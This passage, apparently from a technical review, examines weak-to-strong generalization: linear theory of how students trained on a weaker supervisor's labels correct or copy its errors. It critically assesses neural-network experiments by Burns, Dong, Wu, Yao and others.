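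In the last two rows, retuning the supervisor cannot help because it is already as good as its labels and features allow. The well-aligned feature supplies information about the task, which is a clear case of inductive bias. The very wide student has extra features and a preference for the directions that contain the signal, so its gain depends on both capacity and inductive bias.

The result can also depend on whether choosing the number of features counts as tuning. In the scaling formulas of Wu, Chen and colleagues, suppose the input variances fall as k^(−2) and the signal is fairly concentrated (r = 1). A supervisor with n_t^0.2 random features then has an error that falls at best as n_t^(−0.4), whatever its penalty. A student with at least n_t^0.43 features and n_t pseudo-labels can reach about n_t^(−0.57), so it passes the test if the supervisor's number of features is fixed. But a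 supervisor that could also choose its number of features would reach n_t^(−0.8) from the same true labels, which is also the best rate for any student.

The test can miss the contribution of a student's useful features if the student also corrects a badly tuned supervisor and retuning alone would have achieved as much. It can also make a benefit of the student's unlabelled inputs, which reveal the high-variance directions, look like a benefit of its features. Giving the supervisor those inputs as well would separate the two.

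## Do experiments on neural networks show the same pattern?

The linear results lead to four predictions about neural networks. A student's gain should peak partway through training, and it should disappear once the student reproduces its supervisor's function everywhere. The gain should shrink as the supervisor becomes better tuned. It should also depend less on the student's size than on whether the student's features can express the supervisor's errors. Experiments support the first two predictions fairly well. The evidence for the other two is less direct, because researchers who swap one network for another usually change size, pretraining and features at once.

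### Overfitting to the supervisor

In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained students to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often peaked partway through training and then fell. The decline began before the student had finished one pass through the training data, so it could not have come from memorizing individual labels. The student was learning the supervisor's errors as a general pattern, as a linear student does when it trains for too long on fresh inputs. When supervisor and student were close in size, accuracy usually rose throughout training.

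To measure how much this overfitting hurt performance, Burns and colleagues used true labels to find each student's best stopping point. On the preference task, stopping there raised the recovered fraction of the performance gap by about 5 percentage points. On language classification, it raised the fraction by 15 points compared with full training, and by 10 points compared with a stopping point chosen with the supervisor's labels. As in the linear model, the supervisor's labels were a poor guide to when to stop training.

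Their confidence loss had a larger effect. It trains the student partly on the supervisor's labels and partly on the student's own current predictions, rounded to a definite yes or no. Without the rounding, the second part would have a gradient of zero, because the student already matches its own predictions. Giving that part weight α would then slow learning from the supervisor to 1 − α times the usual speed, which amounts to stopping early. The rounding pushes the student towards answers it already rates as more likely, even where the supervisor's labels differ. With this loss, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap on language classification, compared with about half without it. But no method worked well on every task, and the preference task remained difficult.

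Burns and colleagues also found that larger students agreed less with their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though the larger students had more capacity to copy those mistakes and were trained without early stopping. The linear theory predicts this if the larger models' features cannot easily express the mistakes. However, the larger models had also received more pretraining, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of features.

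### Early correction and later harm

*From Linear to Nonlinear* connects the linear theory to networks that learn their own features. It pairs a linear supervisor with a two-layer ReLU student whose first layer is trained. Each input has three patches, two with signals about the class and one with noise. Some signals are easy for the supervisor to learn. The hard ones can appear with either sign, so ν and −ν indicate the same class. A linear supervisor that scores ν correctly must score −ν incorrectly, and on inputs with only hard signals it does no better than guessing. The student can score both correctly by using separate units for ν and −ν.

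The student learns the hard signals from inputs that contain both kinds. The supervisor labels those inputs correctly using the easy signal, and the student learns that the hard signal also predicts the label. In the main simulation, 40% of inputs had only easy signals, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had both. Half of the hard-only inputs had wrong labels, so the supervisor's expected accuracy was about 85%, and its measured accuracy was 85.1%. Three-quarters of all inputs with a hard signal still had correct labels.

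The researchers trained students on 75, 2,000 and 20,000 pseudo-labels:

- With 75, the student fitted every label, and its test accuracy stayed close to the supervisor's.
- With 2,000, its test accuracy rose more slowly than its training accuracy but ended above the supervisor's.
- With 20,000, its test accuracy was almost perfect early on, while it still disagreed with the wrong labels. Further training made it fit more of those labels and lowered its test accuracy.

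The theory predicts the difference between the first two runs. If a student trains to convergence on limited data, the result depends on

n_s p²‖ν‖⁴/(σ⁴d)

where p is the share of inputs with both kinds of signal and σ is the noise level in each of the d input dimensions. The student generalizes well when this quantity is above some constant, and poorly when it is below a similar one. In the simulation it is about 0.5 for 75 pseudo-labels and 13.5 for 2,000.

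The run with 2,000 pseudo-labels is another case of benign overfitting. With 200,000 trainable weights, the student could fit every label without copying its supervisor on other inputs. But having more weights than examples does not guarantee a gain. The student with 20,000 pseudo-labels had ten times as many weights as examples and still lost its advantage when it trained to convergence.

The researchers prove the early correction, but they only observe the later harm. Their informal explanation is that once the student fits the correctly labelled examples, those examples produce very small gradients. The wrongly labelled ones still produce large gradients, so they dominate training, and the student starts to forget the hard signals. In the linear model, the decline comes instead from the student slowly learning the supervisor's errors in low-variance directions. A mid-training peak in a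 neural network is therefore not enough to show that the network filters errors the way a linear student does.

A second experiment used pairs of handwritten digits. The researchers dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to make them hard signals, surrounded each digit with noise and asked whether the digits were odd or even. The supervisor was a small fully connected network trained on 500 true labels, and the student was a larger convolutional network. Both trained for 300 epochs, or passes through the data, with the same optimizer settings. The average accuracies over five runs were:

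| Pseudo-labels | Supervisor | Student | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06% | 84.62% | −1.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.93% | 88.34% | +2.41 |
| 1,500 | 86.42% | 88.46% | +2.04 |
| 2,000 | 86.69% | 87.44% | +0.75 |
| 2,500 | 85.86% | 86.55% | +0.69 |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory suggests, but the runs varied a lot. The difference between the gains at 1,000 and 2,500 pseudo-labels is 1.7 points, with a standard error of roughly 1 point. The experiment shows that a student can gain with the same number of epochs and optimizer settings as its supervisor. But the two architectures have different inductive biases, so we can't conclude that equal regularization is enough.

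### Noisier supervisors

In the linear theory, a supervisor that keeps a tiny penalty becomes more under-regularized as label noise increases, so its student should have more to correct. Dong and colleagues tested something close to this by adding noise to the labels without changing the two models or their training settings.

Dong and colleagues' main real-world task was to estimate people's ages from the UTKFace collection of 23,708 photographs. The student was CLIP ViT-B/32, a vision model pretrained on images with captions, and the supervisors came from the ResNet family of image classifiers. The researchers froze the pretrained features and fitted only a linear model on top, with a ridge penalty of 0.000001 for every model. The students generally outperformed their supervisors when there were enough true labels and pseudo-labels, so the gains did not require a difference in penalty,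 although the students and supervisors did use different features.

Adding noise to the labels raised the recovered fraction. Randomly flipping labels also raised it in two other tasks, classifying digits and judging whether film reviews were positive. On UTKFace, the recovered fraction fell as the number of true labels grew, which also fits the theory, because a supervisor with more labels fits less noise. With enough true labels, the student did worse than the same model trained directly on those labels.

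These results support the idea that students gain by removing noise their supervisors have fitted. They are only indirect evidence about regularization, because the supervisor's penalty stayed the same. Retuning the supervisor at each noise level would be a better test. The recovered fraction also depends on how well the student would do if trained on true labels, so a higher fraction does not necessarily mean a larger reduction in error.

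The central claim about regularization mismatch remains largely untested in neural networks. Neither Burns and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues took a fixed supervisor and student and varied the penalty, learning rate or training time of each separately. Burns and colleagues varied when the student stopped training, but not when the supervisor did.

### Feature overlap

The linear theory predicts that a student copies the noise in directions that its features share with the supervisor's, and averages out most of the noise in other directions. To test this on UTKFace, Dong and colleagues estimated how many directions each supervisor shared with the CLIP student. They first counted each model's main directions, those needed to capture 99% of the variance of its features. CLIP had 443, and the supervisors had 150 to 615. The recovered fraction tended to be higher when the student shared a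 smaller proportion of the supervisor's directions.

There is a problem with how they measured the overlap. Two networks can have different numbers of features, and the features have no common coordinates. Dong and colleagues lined them up with a random rotation, which carries no information about which features the models share. The result should depend only on the numbers of dimensions, and the reported overlaps confirm this:

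| Supervisor | Number of features | Main directions | Reported overlap | 443 × main directions ÷ smaller number of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 194 | 167.6 | 167.9 |
| ResNet34 | 512 | 150 | 130.0 | 129.8 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 522 | 301.1 | 301.1 |
| ResNet101 | 2,048 | 615 | 354.5 | 354.7 |
| ResNet152 | 2,048 | 589 | 339.9 | 339.7 |

CLIP has 768 features, so the smaller feature count is 512 for the first two supervisors and 768 for the others. The last two columns agree to within 0.2%. The reported overlap is about 87% of the supervisor's directions for the two networks with 512 features and 58% for the three with 2,048. The experiment therefore compares two smaller networks with three larger ones and does not test the effect of shared features. Comparing the two models' feature values on the same photographs would measure overlap better.

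The digit experiment has a similar problem. Its reported overlaps are within 8% of what a random rotation would give, this time with the larger number of features as the divisor.

In the film review experiment, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, so the networks' features could change during training. The student was Electra, with about 110 million weights, and the supervisors were BERT models with 4 to 41 million. They estimated overlap by comparing how the models' outputs respond to individual weights, but the weights of two different networks do not correspond to one another. All the models trained for three epochs at the same learning rate, but only the students used the confidence loss. A gain in this experiment could come from the student's size, its pretraining, the way its features changed or the different loss.

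### Concentrated signals

Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed that strong models are distinguished by a signal concentrated in a few high-variance directions. They looked for this pattern in a CLIP student that learned age estimation from a ResNet18 supervisor. The supervisor had 512 features and was trained on 1,000 true labels with almost no regularization penalty, so it could easily fit noise. During training, the student's coefficients became concentrated in a few directions.

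That observation supports the theory less than it seems to. The student trained for only five epochs, which corresponds to a training time τ of about 1 in the linear model. A student that stops this early will have learned little in directions with a variance far below 1, so its coefficients would probably be concentrated in high-variance directions even if much of the signal lay elsewhere.

In a second test, Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained linear classifiers for five pretrained vision models on 40,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then found the smallest number of highest-variance directions that kept 90% of each model's accuracy. The more accurate models needed fewer directions. This is better evidence for the researchers' account of strength, because the classifiers were trained on true labels with every direction available.

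The same five models also served as students of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with the same settings for each. But the models differ in architecture, size and pretraining method, so the experiment cannot show that differences in their gains come from how concentrated the signal is. This work's evidence for a mid-training peak comes from a calculation for linear models, not from these vision experiments.

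### Same size, different pretraining

Changing the amount of pretraining alters a model's features without altering its size. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with hundreds of checkpoints from Pythia and OLMo, two families of language models whose developers released copies saved at many points during pretraining. Only students from later checkpoints outperformed their supervisors, and the change was abrupt enough for the researchers to call it a phase transition. Gains were also larger when more high-level concepts corresponded to single directions in the student's internal activations.

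This is good evidence that size alone does not make a language model a strong student, because checkpoints of the same model have the same number of weights. It does not show which effect of pretraining matters. A later checkpoint has better features, but it may also be more accurate before fine-tuning. A model with little pretraining would also probably do poorly even with true labels.

Yao and colleagues give a theoretical reason why the starting point can matter. In their model, the true answer is a nonlinear function of a single direction in the input, and the student must find that direction. For some functions, a student that starts from a random direction makes almost no progress, even with true labels, if the number of examples is only proportional to the number of dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a correlation of about 0.01 with the true one, which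 puts the two more than 89 degrees apart. Pretraining helps by finding a high-variance direction close to the true one.

If w is the student's direction and w* the true one, the student's expected training step is guaranteed to move it closer to the truth while

‖w − w*‖ > φ/μ

Here φ is an upper bound on how much the supervisor's errors can distort the gradient, and μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student towards the truth. The guarantee applies only near the true direction. For three example functions, the proven region has a radius of 0.6 to 6.1 degrees, depending on the function, although students in simulations succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away.

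This predicts early improvement followed by a plateau, whereas the linear theory predicts an eventual decline. The two are compatible because the guarantee does not cover training after the student reaches the distance φ/μ. In this model, the supervisor's direction fits its own labels perfectly, so a student that keeps training could end up copying it. The guarantee also cannot establish a gain if the supervisor is already within φ/μ of the truth. The supervisor must be within that distance, because the gradient is zero at its direction.

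This failure from a random start has no equivalent in the linear theory, because a linear student's features are fixed and gradient descent with enough inputs reaches the best fit from any starting point. Yao and colleagues accept that students can gain without pretraining in some theoretical models, including through strong regularization. Their claim that pretraining plays a central role covers only language models.

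### Does a larger capability gap help?

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) compares supervisors and students of different sizes, but its training method is quite different from the two-stage setup. The supervisor generates whole responses to prompts by comparing a small language model before and after preference training and favoring words that became more likely. The student first learns to reproduce these responses, then trains to prefer them to its own using direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

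Students improved more when their supervisors were closer to them in size. Students with 7 billion parameters improved much more with a supervisor of the same size than with one of 1.5 billion. This shows that a student can improve without being larger than its supervisor. But the study measured improvement over the student's own starting point, not over the supervisor. By that measure, a student that copied its supervisor exactly would improve more with a better supervisor, although its weak-to-strong gain would always be zero.

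Its baseline results allow a more direct comparison. Researchers fine-tuned larger students on ordinary responses from 3-billion-parameter models that had not yet received the study's preference training. The scores are average win rates on two tests of instruction following:

| Model family | Supervisor | Student before training | Student after training | Student with confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
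| Qwen2.5 | 22.8 | 35.2 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3 | 21.8 | 26.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 |

The Qwen student lost nearly all of its initial advantage over its supervisor, and the Llama student ended up well below its supervisor. Students trained with the confidence loss scored about two points higher in both families, but they still did much worse than before training.

A linear student that starts with some knowledge of the task would lose its advantage in a similar way. If its coefficient in a direction of variance v starts at b₀ and the supervisor's is b_t, then after training time τ it is

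exp(−vτ) b₀ + (1 − exp(−vτ)) b_t

As training continues, the student's own knowledge fades and the supervisor's function replaces it, however good the starting point was. This can explain why the Qwen student fell to its supervisor's level, but not why the Llama student ended so far below its supervisor.
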